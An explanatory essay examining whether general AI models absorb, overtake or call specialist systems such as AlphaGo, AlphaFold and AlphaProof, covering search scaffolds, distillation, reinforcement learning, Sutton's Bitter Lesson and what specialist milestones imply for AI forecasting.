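# Absorption of specialized search systems into general AI models

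## Specialist systems, general models and the question between them

A *specialist system* is an AI system built or trained for one domain. Google DeepMind, for example, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go and AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. A *generalist model* is a single model meant to work across many domains, though it can also become expert in a particular field. Most generalist models today are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word).

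In several fields, specialist systems reached expert level first and general models became strong later. Some people who study AI progress think the general models absorbed the specialists' work. Others think general models would have become strong anyway, or that specialist systems will keep their lead where it matters most. Telling these accounts apart takes some knowledge of how the systems work.

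### What a search adds to a network

A network's *policy* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible next steps, given the situation so far. The steps are legal moves for a Go network and tokens for a language model. A language model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next token. Because each draw is random, the same request can produce a different text each time, and a correct answer can have a non-negligible probability but still not appear in most attempts.

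A *search scaffold* is code around a model that generates many candidate moves, steps or answers, tests them, and selects among them. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list of dates, and any single attempt has a 2% chance of being correct. A scaffold can request 100 programs, run each one on test lists whose correct order is known, and submit the program that passes the most tests. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of n programs is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 87% for p = 0.02 and n = 100. The network has not changed, so the improvement comes from the extra computation and the tests. Without the tests, a user would have to pick one of the 100 programs blindly, with only a 2% chance of picking a correct one.

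Repeated sampling solves fewer real problems than the formula predicts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues from software projects. The share of issues for which the language model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct produced a working fix rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, well above the 43% that was then the best result for a single attempt. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved, 250 samples would have solved practically all of them. Instead, 44% stayed unsolved, which means that for many issues the model had almost no chance of producing a correct fix in any one sample. In fields without an automatic check, the usual substitutes are to take the most common answer or to have a second model score the candidates. Both stopped improving after several hundred samples.

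Systems for programming contests used the same method on a far larger scale. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Programming* (2022) describes how AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind specialist, generated up to a million programs for one problem and discarded those that failed the example tests. It then grouped the remaining programs by their behaviour on further test inputs and submitted programs from the groups one at a time, which avoided using several submissions on the same bug. This method depends on good tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that two earlier benchmarks often marked wrong programs as correct because their tests covered too few cases. A scaffold that relied on such tests would submit some wrong programs.

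Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero search over sequences of moves rather than finished answers. They divide the work in a similar way, with the policy generating candidates and the search selecting which to keep.

### Two ways to train the gain into the model

A scaffold that samples 100 programs has to run the model 100 times on every new problem. Developers would rather have a model that gets the answer right the first time, and they have two main methods for training one.

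*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another model or procedure, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a single network to imitate a group of networks. Averaging the predictions of many networks improves almost any machine-learning method, but running all of them for every user can take too much computation. The student usually learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities and not just from its top answer. If the teacher gives answer y the probability p_T(y) and the student gives it p_S(y), training reduces −Σ p_T(y) log p_S(y), which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A teacher that puts 80% on "wolf" and 19% on "husky" shows the student that the two animals look alike, which the label "wolf" alone would not. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019)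 attributes the method's appeal to the apparent ability of any student to learn from any teacher, and questions whether this holds. The teacher can also be a model together with its scaffold. In the example of the dates, developers would run the 100-sample search on thousands of programming problems, keep the winning programs, and train the model to write programs like them at the first attempt.

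*Reinforcement learning* (RL) means training a model by rewarding outputs that succeed. It requires a way to score each attempt but no teacher. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely and those that led to failure less likely. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explained in early 2025 how the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its reasoning model R1 this way. The reward depended only on the final answer and not on the steps leading to it, yet the model learned to write long chains of reasoning that improved its results. RL works best where attempts are easy to check. Software can check a mathematical proof automatically, and a model can produce many proofs in parallel, whereas a robot arm can take several minutes to make a single attempt at putting a dish in a dishwasher.

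### What can pass from a specialist to a generalist

A specialist project produces more than the finished system, and four different things can travel from it to a generalist.

General models can adopt techniques from specialist systems without using their data. Researchers had shown that RL worked in Go and the video game StarCraft II well before it greatly improved language models' reasoning. However, Epoch AI noted that attempts to improve language models with Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of move-by-move search AlphaGo used, had been only modestly successful.

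A specialist system's games, proofs or programs can be used as worked examples to train a general model, which amounts to distillation with the specialist as teacher. The idea predates current general models. *Noisy Self-Knowledge Distillation for Text Summarization* (2020) cites 2019 work by Clark and colleagues, who used several single-task teachers to train one student on all the tasks.

Developers can also reuse the specialist's tasks and automatic checkers to train a generalist by RL, without showing it how the specialist solved any of the problems. AlphaProof, a specialist for proving theorems, depended on a collection of this kind, which other systems could also use. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company used a version of its generalist Gemini to translate about a million problems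 from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Last, the generalist can use the specialist as a tool. For example, it can send the specialist a protein sequence and read back the predicted structure. The generalist then learns nothing about proteins except when to call the specialist.

Three terms describe how a generalist can become good at a specialist's job. In *absorption*, the generalist gains the ability by training on the specialist's techniques, outputs, tasks or checkers. In *overtaking*, the generalist passes the specialist without having trained on anything the specialist produced. In *tool use*, the generalist calls the specialist, which stays a separate system.

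Of absorption, overtaking and tool use, only absorption means that the specialist work caused the generalist's gain. If nobody had built the specialist, the generalist would have been weaker or would have reached the same level later in a case of absorption, but would be just as capable in a case of overtaking. In a case of tool use, the combined system would be weaker without the specialist, but the generalist's own ability never rose, which disconnecting the tool would confirm.

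Scores alone cannot distinguish absorption from overtaking, because in both cases the general model matches or beats the specialist. For example, a version of xAI's Grok-3 that had not been set up as a reasoning model did well on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and Epoch AI took this to suggest that xAI had trained it on the outputs of reasoning models. That may well be right, but training on some other data could have produced the same results. Better evidence would be the developer's account of the training data, or a comparison of the same model trained with and without the specialist's material.

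Some cases are hard to judge even with good records. AlphaGeometry 2, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, pairs a language model with a separate symbolic engine, which looks a little like tool use, but the whole system is a specialist because its developers trained the language model from scratch for geometry. Checkers are hard to attribute because many were developed independently of any specialist. Lean existed before AlphaProof, and a generalist that trains on Lean proofs may owe more to the people who built Lean than to any specialist. Generalists can also improve specialists. AlphaProof began from a pre-trained language model and relied on Gemini to translate its problems, so it benefited from improvements in general models. Advances in language models could therefore improve both kinds of system at the same time, even where neither has learned from the other.

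### Why forecasters care

The distinction matters partly because forecasters use specialists to predict what generalists will do. They do this with a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. A city estimating how long a new metro line will take can look up how long earlier lines took, but it has to decide whether to count all metro lines or only those dug under old city centres. Both choices are reasonable, and they can give very different forecasts.

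The new question in AI is how long a general system will take to cross the human range, from the level of a mediocre performer to that of the best. According to the discussion post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, the width of that range determines how long the world will have between AI that matters economically and AI that could threaten human existence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that human minds occupy a narrow band, so a machine that reached the level of a "village idiot" would soon reach Einstein's.

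In several narrow skills, however, programs took decades to cross the range of human ability. The research project AI Impacts found in *The range of human intelligence* that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1300, somewhat above a beginner, to the world champion's 2800. Checkers programs also took about forty years, from a respectable amateur level in 1952 to a win over the second-highest-rated player in history in 1994. Go programs took more than thirty years to get from the level of a human beginner to AlphaGo's victories of 2017, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). The blog Slate Star Codex concluded in 2017 that computers had needed decades to get from mediocre to genius "in field after field".

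AI Impacts pointed out that the fields were mostly board games, that general intelligence might behave differently, and that past crossing times are less useful for forecasting if future progress comes by a substantially different route. Its later *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found a much faster case, in which image classifiers took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

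A more basic objection is that single domains are the wrong kind of case. A reviewer raised it in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, in response to Davidson's (2023) forecast in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured the distance as a ratio of training computation, adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, and his model's median time for the whole transition was about three years. The reviewer objected to using evidence about how ability grows with computation inside one domain. The full range of human skill at Go can make the distance look too long, because only the best players earn a living from the game and most of the range has no economic value.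 But a single domain can also make the distance look too short, because it leaves out how much harder some domains are for machines than others. The reviewer noted that AI had already crossed the whole human range in some fields and had not entered it in others. Because the two errors point in opposite directions, no simple correction to the Go figure will work. The reviewer was writing about computation, but the objection applies to crossing times with little change.

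Forecasters can also measure generalists directly. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a 2026 forum post, places groups of people on the same scale as AI models. The groups' scores come from human baselines in the published literature, so a model can be compared with, for example, a specialist with a PhD. The method assumes that one common ability underlies all tasks. The post acknowledges that this is only approximately true, since models and people have different strengths and weaknesses. The speed at which AI crosses the human range still matters in newer forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from a trend in coding ability rather than from board games, but its path to superintelligence still includes crossing the human range in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments. The speed of that crossing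 partly determines the forecast's dates.

The weight we should give the old crossing times depends on how general models acquire their abilities. If they absorb specialist systems, they have inherited methods that took some of the decades spent on chess and Go to develop. But if they overtake specialist systems by other means, those decades were spent on a different technology and may be a poor guide to how fast general models will improve.

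When a general model reaches expert level in a domain where a specialist system already had, how much of its gain comes from what the specialist's developers produced? Is a specialist's success therefore any evidence of when, and how fast, general models will follow?

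## The case that specialists are stepping stones

On one view, specialist systems are temporary. Developers build them because no general model can do the job yet, then train what they gained from them into general models and no longer need the specialists. Supporters of this view often start from a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped pioneer reinforcement learning.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

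Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that make use of computation had been by far the most effective over 70 years of AI research. The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but most researchers work as if the amount available to them will stay the same. If it did, building in human knowledge of the domain would be almost the only way to improve a program. But much more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, and the methods that can use it then outperform the others.

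Sutton thought the same pattern had recurred across the field. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but later the gains level off and the built-in knowledge can even obstruct progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up computation through search and learning. He allowed that researchers could combine the two approaches, but said they tended not to, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, and because built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it less able to benefit from extra computation.

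He gave four main examples:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played.
- **Go.** Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game. About 20 years after the chess match, programs succeeded by searching at scale and by learning from games against themselves how good each position was.
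- **Speech recognition.** In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Computer vision.** Early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks have dropped nearly all of this and work much better.

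The chess example is less clear-cut than it looks, because Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, also relied on human knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, pointed out in his notes on the essay that the program judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert chess knowledge. Search may still have decided the match.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues against building human knowledge of a domain into a system, though people sometimes cite it against any elaborate machinery around a model. It names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. A search scaffold can contain both general search and hand-built knowledge. Drawing more samples and running more tests is a general method that improves with computation, so the essay gives no reason to expect it to disappear. A rule that engineers devised for one kind of contest, such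 as AlphaCode's way of grouping programs before submitting them, is closer to what Sutton warned against.

A general method also need not produce a general model. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. Self-play and tree search can train one network for Go and another for chess without producing a system that plays both. Sutton's examples are about which methods win, and the winning systems in chess and Go were specialists. The stepping-stone view therefore also has to assume that a single model trained on many domains will benefit more from added computation than separate systems for each domain.

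Sutton might reject the most direct route from specialist to generalist, which is to train a general model on a specialist's output. He ended the essay by asking for agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Seven years later, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed called synthetic data (training data made by machines) "a big mistake". A specialist's games, proofs and programs are synthetic data. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that instead keep learning from their own experience.

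### Noam Brown and the scaffolds

The best-known person to apply the lesson to scaffolds is Noam Brown of OpenAI, who shares credit for o1, the company's first reasoning model. He had spent years building specialists. In 2015 a poker program from his group at Carnegie Mellon University lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands. His later programs, which planned ahead during play, were superhuman. He also worked on Cicero, which placed in the top 10% of human players at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation.

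In June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that much of what developers were building, including harnesses (another word for scaffolds), would "eventually be washed away by scale". He added that "the ideal harness is no harness". His main evidence was that, before reasoning models existed, engineers had put a lot of work into systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. OpenAI then trained models that reasoned when simply given the question, and in many ways the earlier systems made their answers worse. Brown expected the same to happen with the scaffolds that people were building around reasoning models. He also expected routers, the programs that decide which of several models should handle a request, to disappear, because OpenAI wanted a single unified model.

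Brown held to this view even when it made his own company's models look bad. Other developers had tested language models on the video game Pokémon with custom harnesses. Brown wanted to test o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, without one, although the model did not get very far. He preferred to make the model better at everything and let its Pokémon score rise as a result. The scaffold-free model he had in mind could still use tools. For example, a chess-playing model could call a tool to check whether a move was legal, but it should not be able to make an illegal move and then take it back.

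Brown agreed that scaffolds were useful at the time, but he advised developers not to spend six months building something that might be obsolete in six months. He was more positive about reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further by RL on the customer's own tasks. The customer could reuse the data collected for this on each better model that came out. This is close to the stepping-stone view on a small scale, since developers discard the machinery and keep the tasks and data. But Brown also said that the general model would often lack such data, which leaves room for specialised versions.

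Brown valued search but thought the existing methods were too narrow. He said that in poker, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, letting a program think before acting had helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. In two-player Texas hold'em, the opponent's two hidden cards allow 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands, so a program can list them all and give each a probability. In Stratego, a board game with 40 hidden pieces a side, a player can set up the pieces in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways, even counting identical pieces as interchangeable, which is too many for any program to list. Researchers might extend the poker methods to Stratego or the card game Magic: The Gathering, but that would not make a language model superhuman at writing code. Brown thought it more valuable to work on general reasoning, and expected that a general model would one day play Magic at a superhuman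 level "out of the box".

That last prediction is a case of overtaking, because a general model cannot learn from a superhuman Magic program if nobody ever builds one. Brown's remarks strongly support the claim that specialists and scaffolds are temporary, but they give less support to the claim that general models get their abilities from them.

Brown did describe one way techniques had passed from games to language models. AlphaGo's developers first trained it on human games, then added search during play, and with AlphaZero moved on to self-play. Language models had followed the first two steps, with internet text in place of human games and long chains of reasoning in place of tree search. Brown doubted that the third step would transfer as easily. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, self-play converges on a strategy that, on average,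 does not lose to any opponent. He expected the same kind of self-play to produce strange behaviour in mathematics, which has no opponent.

A month later an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025) preserved the researchers' posts about it in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Brown contrasted the model with earlier results in Go, poker, Diplomacy and the video game Dota, where researchers had typically spent years "making an AI that masters one narrow domain and does little else". His colleague Alexander Wei denied that the team had used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had made a similar case for general models in programming, reporting that o3 outscored a sibling model with hand-designed contest strategies.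 In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The company stressed that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or "scaffolded to search through proof strategies".

These statements are good evidence that a mathematical scaffold was unnecessary in those cases, but weaker evidence of where the ability came from. A general-purpose model could still have trained using problems, proofs or checkers from a specialist project, and OpenAI's descriptions are compatible with either absorption or overtaking.

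In the spring of 2026, a year after predicting the end of scaffolds, Brown described them as running the longest tasks. In *RL for LLMs*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Brown (2026) told students that o1 had worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and the olympiad model for hours, while "today, scaffolds operate over days/weeks". His prediction and the lecture are compatible if each scaffold is temporary but developers keep building new ones for tasks that models cannot yet do alone.

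Brown also suggested in the lecture that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall, so a very expensive run shows what ordinary users will soon have. He applied this to safety testing. Evaluators usually spend less than $100 on a test, while a state could spend $10 million on running a model. According to lecture notes by a student, Liu, in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, evaluators should therefore project how a model's abilities grow with the computation it is allowed. If Brown is right, today's scaffolded systems show what later models will be able to do. He also predicted that AI agents would specialise as people do, which could mean many copies of one general model with different experience. He closed with Sutton's line about search and learning.

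### Google's move to general agents

Google built many of the best-known specialists, so its shift toward general systems is some evidence that specialists are stepping stones. In May 2026 Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's scientific work, and Yossi Matias, who runs Google Research, wrote in *Gemini for Science* that they expected the next period of scientific discovery to come from "general agents" rather than from "narrow, specialized models". In July Kohli told the Financial Times that the company had spent nine years on single grand challenges and that "the strategy has evolved" to include systems powered by Gemini, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. By August DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team, as Scientific American noted in *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*.

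The products that Kohli and Matias announced still depended on both scaffolds and specialists. One is a search scaffold that generates thousands of variations of a program in parallel and scores each one. Another gives an agent access to more than 30 biological databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database of predicted structures and AlphaGenome, a specialist for interpreting DNA. The two executives therefore used "general agents" to mean general models that direct other systems. This is tool use, even if such agents were to make every future discovery.

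Kohli had described how the company got there in a 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*. DeepMind first adapted AlphaZero into AlphaTensor, a specialist that looked for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and improved on results that had stood for 50 years. Its next system, FunSearch, used a language model to propose short pieces of code and an evaluator to score them, but a researcher had to supply a template for the algorithm. AlphaEvolve needs no template and searches over whole programs in several programming languages. Kohli credited this line of work with finding a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in 48 multiplications instead of the previous 49.

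Over these three systems the network became much more general, which fits the stepping-stone view well, but the search remained. Kohli attributed the discoveries to a language model "coupled with a harness", meaning the evaluator and the search procedure. He said AlphaEvolve could work on any problem for which someone could write a quick and trustworthy evaluator. The evaluator was the main part that remained specific to each domain.

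Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, holds a longer-term version of this view. In January 2025 Semafor, a news site, asked him whether Gemini would become the one model for both robotics and drug discovery. He answered that "eventually, it will be", as the field approaches artificial general intelligence. He thought Gemini already suited robotics but biology still needed more specialised systems.

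### The argument in steps

Neither Sutton nor Brown nor Google's executives set out the whole argument, but their remarks can support a chain of four premises and a conclusion:

1. A specialist's success proves that a machine can reach a certain level in a domain, and the project leaves behind data, tasks and checkers.
2. Developers can use this material to train the ability into a general model.
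3. AI companies have good reason to do so.
4. The general model then matches the specialist after a short *absorption lag*, the time between the specialist reaching a level and a general model reaching it without that specialist.
5. Specialist milestones therefore forecast generalist ones.

A match or contest result can show that a machine reached a given level, but not that a single network can reach it. AlphaGo's strength, for example, came from its network and its search together. Testing the claim about leftover material requires listing what each project produced and who could use it. Proofs that a company keeps private can help only its own models. An evaluator like the ones AlphaEvolve uses is easier to share, because once someone has written it, any other system can be trained or tested against it.

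Researchers could test whether developers can train the specialist's ability into a general model by comparing the same model trained with and without the specialist's material. Both versions would get new problems, equal computation and no external search. Researchers would also have to check that the material had not made the model worse at other things. Domains without automatic checkers need separate evidence. Brown answered doubts about these domains by pointing to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes research reports, which have no simple test of success. Its popularity suggests that training can work without an exact checker, but this is little evidence of transfer from a specialist, because the comparison involved no specialist.

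Part of the business case is that training a specialist's ability into a general model can cost less than running the specialist's search on every problem. Suppose the training costs F, the search costs s per problem, and asking the trained model costs m per problem. Training saves money once n(s − m) > F, where n is the number of problems. If the search costs $5 per problem, the model costs 5 cents and training costs $10 million, a company breaks even at about two million problems. Paying for computation once, in training, so that each later use needs less is called *amortization*. It favours abilities that many people use, and a company may do better to keep a rarely used specialist as a tool.

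Companies have a second reason to absorb specialists, which does not depend on customers. A model trained on its predecessor's successful searches starts out better at searching and produces better training material for its successor. Developers' accounts of how they train their models would show how common this is. Cases in which a company could have absorbed a specialist but chose to call it as a tool would be just as useful.

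Measuring the lag requires two dates for each domain, with the specialist and the general model taking the same test under comparable conditions. It also requires counting domains where no general model has caught up. Suppose general models took one, two and three years to match specialists in three domains, and in a fourth the specialist has stayed ahead for eight years so far. The average lag is two years over the three finished cases, but at least three and a half over all four. Someone also has to define a short lag in advance, because "eventually", the word that both Brown and Hassabis used, is compatible with a lag of any length.

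The appropriate test of the conclusion is a forecasting contest. One group of forecasters would see only the past scores of general models, and another would also see the dates of specialist milestones. If the second group did better on domains that neither had seen, the milestones would provide information that the past scores don't. Researchers could check Brown's rule about falling costs in a similar way, by recording what million-dollar runs achieve this year and seeing how much of it a $100 run can do next year.

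## The case that specialists and scaffolds last

Some people who build general models reject parts of this argument. One group expects specialist systems to survive as tools that general models call. Another accepts that every scaffold will become obsolete, but expects developers to keep replacing each with a more ambitious one.

### Specialists as lasting tools

In January 2025 Hassabis thought Gemini would eventually be the one model for both robotics and drug discovery. By April 2026 he expected general models such as Gemini and Claude to use systems like AlphaFold as tools. In a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said he did not think everything would end up in "one giant brain", because that would cause "too much regression". Putting all the proteins into Gemini would harm its language skills, he said, and "we don't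 need Gemini to do protein folding". He thought the general model might even train the specialist, but the two would stay separate.

Hassabis claimed that the extra training would do damage and bring little benefit. The benefit depends partly on cost. Under the break-even condition n(s − m) > F, training recovers its cost only if running the specialist costs more per problem than using the general model. A chess engine that runs on a laptop may well be cheaper, in which case s − m is negative and training never recovers its cost, however many problems there are. A separate program can also be exact, as a calculator is, whereas a network that has learned to multiply can still make mistakes. Developers can also correct or replace the program without retraining the general model.

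Another argument for separate systems is that some domains use data that suits text models badly. AlphaFold predicts the positions of atoms in space, and weather models work on grids of measurements. A global temperature map with a point every quarter of a degree has 721 × 1,440 points, or just over a million, so writing it out as text would take at least a million tokens. Wind and pressure would add more. Such data makes absorption more expensive but doesn't rule it out, because general models don't have to read everything as text. Developers have already extended them to images and sound. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, discussed Omni, a single model meant to replace several separate systems, in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*.

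The line between model and tool is also partly a design choice. In podcast excerpts that Gallardo collected in *Demis Hassabis en el podcast Release Notes*, Hassabis said that for people anything outside the body is a tool, but that in a digital system the line between the system and its tools can blur. Developers could train the main model to play chess or let it call AlphaZero or the chess engine Stockfish.

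Google's scientific products use the second arrangement. Quartz (2026) reported that in Google's internal testing, the company's bundle of biological databases and tools helped researchers finish a complex analysis of a rare genetic disease in minutes rather than hours. That is a good reason to give agents specialist tools, but to show that tools are better than absorption, Google would have to compare the agent with a general model trained to do the specialists' work itself.

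Google DeepMind also kept its mathematical specialists after a general model outscored them. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a version of Gemini earned 35 a year later. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the Gemini result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, where they wrote that "we also continue making progress on our formal systems". They expected the most useful agents to combine fluent language with verified reasoning. The olympiad's graders had to read Gemini's proofs, whereas a computer can check a proof written in Lean. A specialist can be worth keeping for its guarantees even when its score is lower, although a general model that learned to write Lean well would weaken this case.

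Supporters of the persistent-tool view can accept step 1 of the stepping-stone argument, that a specialist's success proves something and leaves useful material behind. They mainly deny step 3, that companies have good reason to train the ability into a general model. If Hassabis is right about regression, step 2 also fails in practice, because developers could add the new ability only by damaging existing ones. AlphaFold's success would then be good evidence of when a general model with tools can predict protein structures, but poor evidence of when one will do so unaided.

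### Scaffolds that move

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, argued that the best results increasingly came from "compound systems with multiple components". Jared Quincy Davis, one of those colleagues, who runs a company in this field, argued in TWIML AI's *Infrastructure Scaling and Compound AI Systems with Jared Quincy Davis* (2025) that a combination of models can be faster, more accurate and cheaper than a single one. The 2024 essay came out before reasoning models, which Brown says made many such systems pointless.

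More recent defenders of scaffolds concede his point about individual ones. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic gave a detailed example in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026). An earlier scaffold ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon when it seemed to be nearing the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. To avoid this, the scaffold repeatedly started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Rajasekaran dropped the restarts and built a more ambitious scaffold. One agent expanded a short request into a full specification, another wrote the program one feature at a time, and a third clicked through the running program looking for faults.

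Rajasekaran asked this scaffold and a single agent to build the same program, a tool for making retro video games. In the single agent's version, the games did not respond to the player. The scaffold's version worked but cost more than 20 times as much. After Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the feature-by-feature structure and moved the testing to the end of the run. The testing agent was now a waste of money on tasks the new model could do reliably, but on harder ones it still caught serious gaps, such as a record button in a music program that didn't record anything. Rajasekaran concluded that the space of interesting scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves". This conclusion rests on one engineer's judgement of a few programs, so we can't tell from it how common the pattern is.

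Repeated sampling shows how the pattern could continue. Suppose a scaffold makes 3,000 independent attempts at each problem and can recognise a correct answer. If the model solves problem A once in a thousand attempts, the scaffold has a 95% chance of solving it. If the model solves problem B once in a million attempts, the scaffold's chance is only 0.3%. Now suppose a better model solves A nine times out of ten and B once in a thousand. Nobody needs the scaffold for A any more, but it is now worth running on B, where its chance of success has risen to 95%. This can continue as long as people have harder problems whose answers they can check.

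Google DeepMind's scaffolds developed in a similar way. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that FunSearch had relied on weaker models, and that AlphaEvolve needs far fewer evaluations to find something new, even though its search is much larger. He also described an early version of Co-Scientist, in which copies of Gemini propose, criticise and rank scientific ideas. Its first answers might differ little from Gemini's own, but its later answers were much better after days of computation. Kohli suggested that this may be because Gemini is better at judging ideas than producing them. If so, the gain could shrink once models become equally good at both.

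The later version described in Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) fits both rival views. It ranks hypotheses in a tournament that draws on AlphaGo and AlphaStar, the company's StarCraft II specialist, and spends most of its computation verifying them. It can also call AlphaFold as a tool, a feature the company was testing with selected research partners.

Better models can even create a need for more complicated scaffolds. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, engineers called the restarts "dead weight" on Opus 4.5 but expected scaffolds to keep evolving. They had first put everything in one computing environment because earlier models could not manage several. When newer models could, the single environment became the limitation, so they rebuilt the system to let a model send work to many. Similarly, *Harness Engineering*, a post on the software developer Martin Fowler's website,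 quotes OpenAI's developers as saying that their hardest challenges now lay in "designing environments, feedback loops, and control systems".

Hans Gundlach, Zachary Brown and colleagues also expected scaffolds to stay important or become more so. They found that in extreme cases, changing the scaffold made the same score about 100 times cheaper to reach, but they had too little data over time to measure a trend. They suggested that a company could train its model inside its own scaffold so that the two improve together, as Anthropic could with Claude and its programming scaffold, Claude Code. Such training might make the model more dependent on the scaffold.

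The same researchers said their forecast could be wrong because future models may design whatever tools they need as they go. It is unclear which side this would support, since engineers would no longer have to build scaffolds, much as Noam Brown predicted, but code around the model would still do some of the work.

Kilpatrick said scaffolds last roughly 12 months before models absorb them. Rajasekaran's account fits that figure, since Anthropic's restarts became unnecessary within one model generation. The disagreement is about whether the next scaffold will add as much as the last one.

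Supporters of the moving-scaffold view can accept steps 1 to 3, and even step 4 if it refers to a fixed level of performance. A general model may well match last year's scaffolded system. But they expect it to trail the best scaffolded system of its own time, because developers will have built a new scaffold around the better model. If they are right, old milestones could help forecast what a bare model will do, but a forecast of what AI can do at a given date would also have to account for the scaffold.

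### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton has questioned whether language models are an example of his own "Bitter Lesson". In September 2025, Patel asked him in *Richard Sutton* about people who cite the essay as a reason to scale up language models. Sutton agreed that the models use massive computation, but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from experience to perform much better and replace them. Language models would then be one more approach that built in human knowledge, which helped at first, and was later outperformed.

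Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, because imitating people lets it get some answers right, which RL can then reward. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers had always become locked into the approach based on human knowledge. AlphaZero's results in Go are some support for his view, since it did better without human games. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. It is less clear that an agent could learn law or medicine from scratch.

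Sutton made an exception for mathematics. He said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is more like ordinary planning, and that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. The physical world, by contrast, "has to be learned". His doubts therefore bear little on the olympiad results and much more on robotics or laboratory science.

In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that language models were a positive example of the lesson because they had made an enormous increase in computation useful, but also a negative one because they learn from the internet, which is finite. He and Javed base their alternative on the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. On this view, an agent can only approximate the world, so it has to keep adjusting to the part it is in. A language model's weights (the numbers set during training) do not change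 while people use it. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Human experts would have to work out what the right training data was before anyone could generate it.

This is an objection to step 2 in domains where a specialist's recorded outputs leave out too much of the world. It is not a defence of today's specialists, because they also depend on data and simulators that people chose. Sutton expects agents that learn continually to replace today's general models.

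### Common ground and points in dispute

Brown, Hassabis and Anthropic's engineers agree that scaffolds can currently add to what a model does alone, and that individual scaffolds go out of date. They also expect general models to use at least some tools. Hassabis and Brown see the reasoning of current models as continuing ideas from AlphaGo. Hassabis said his company was re-examining Monte Carlo tree search for use with general models, and he told the newsletter Big Technology that a hybrid of a neural network and this kind of search might count as artificial general intelligence.

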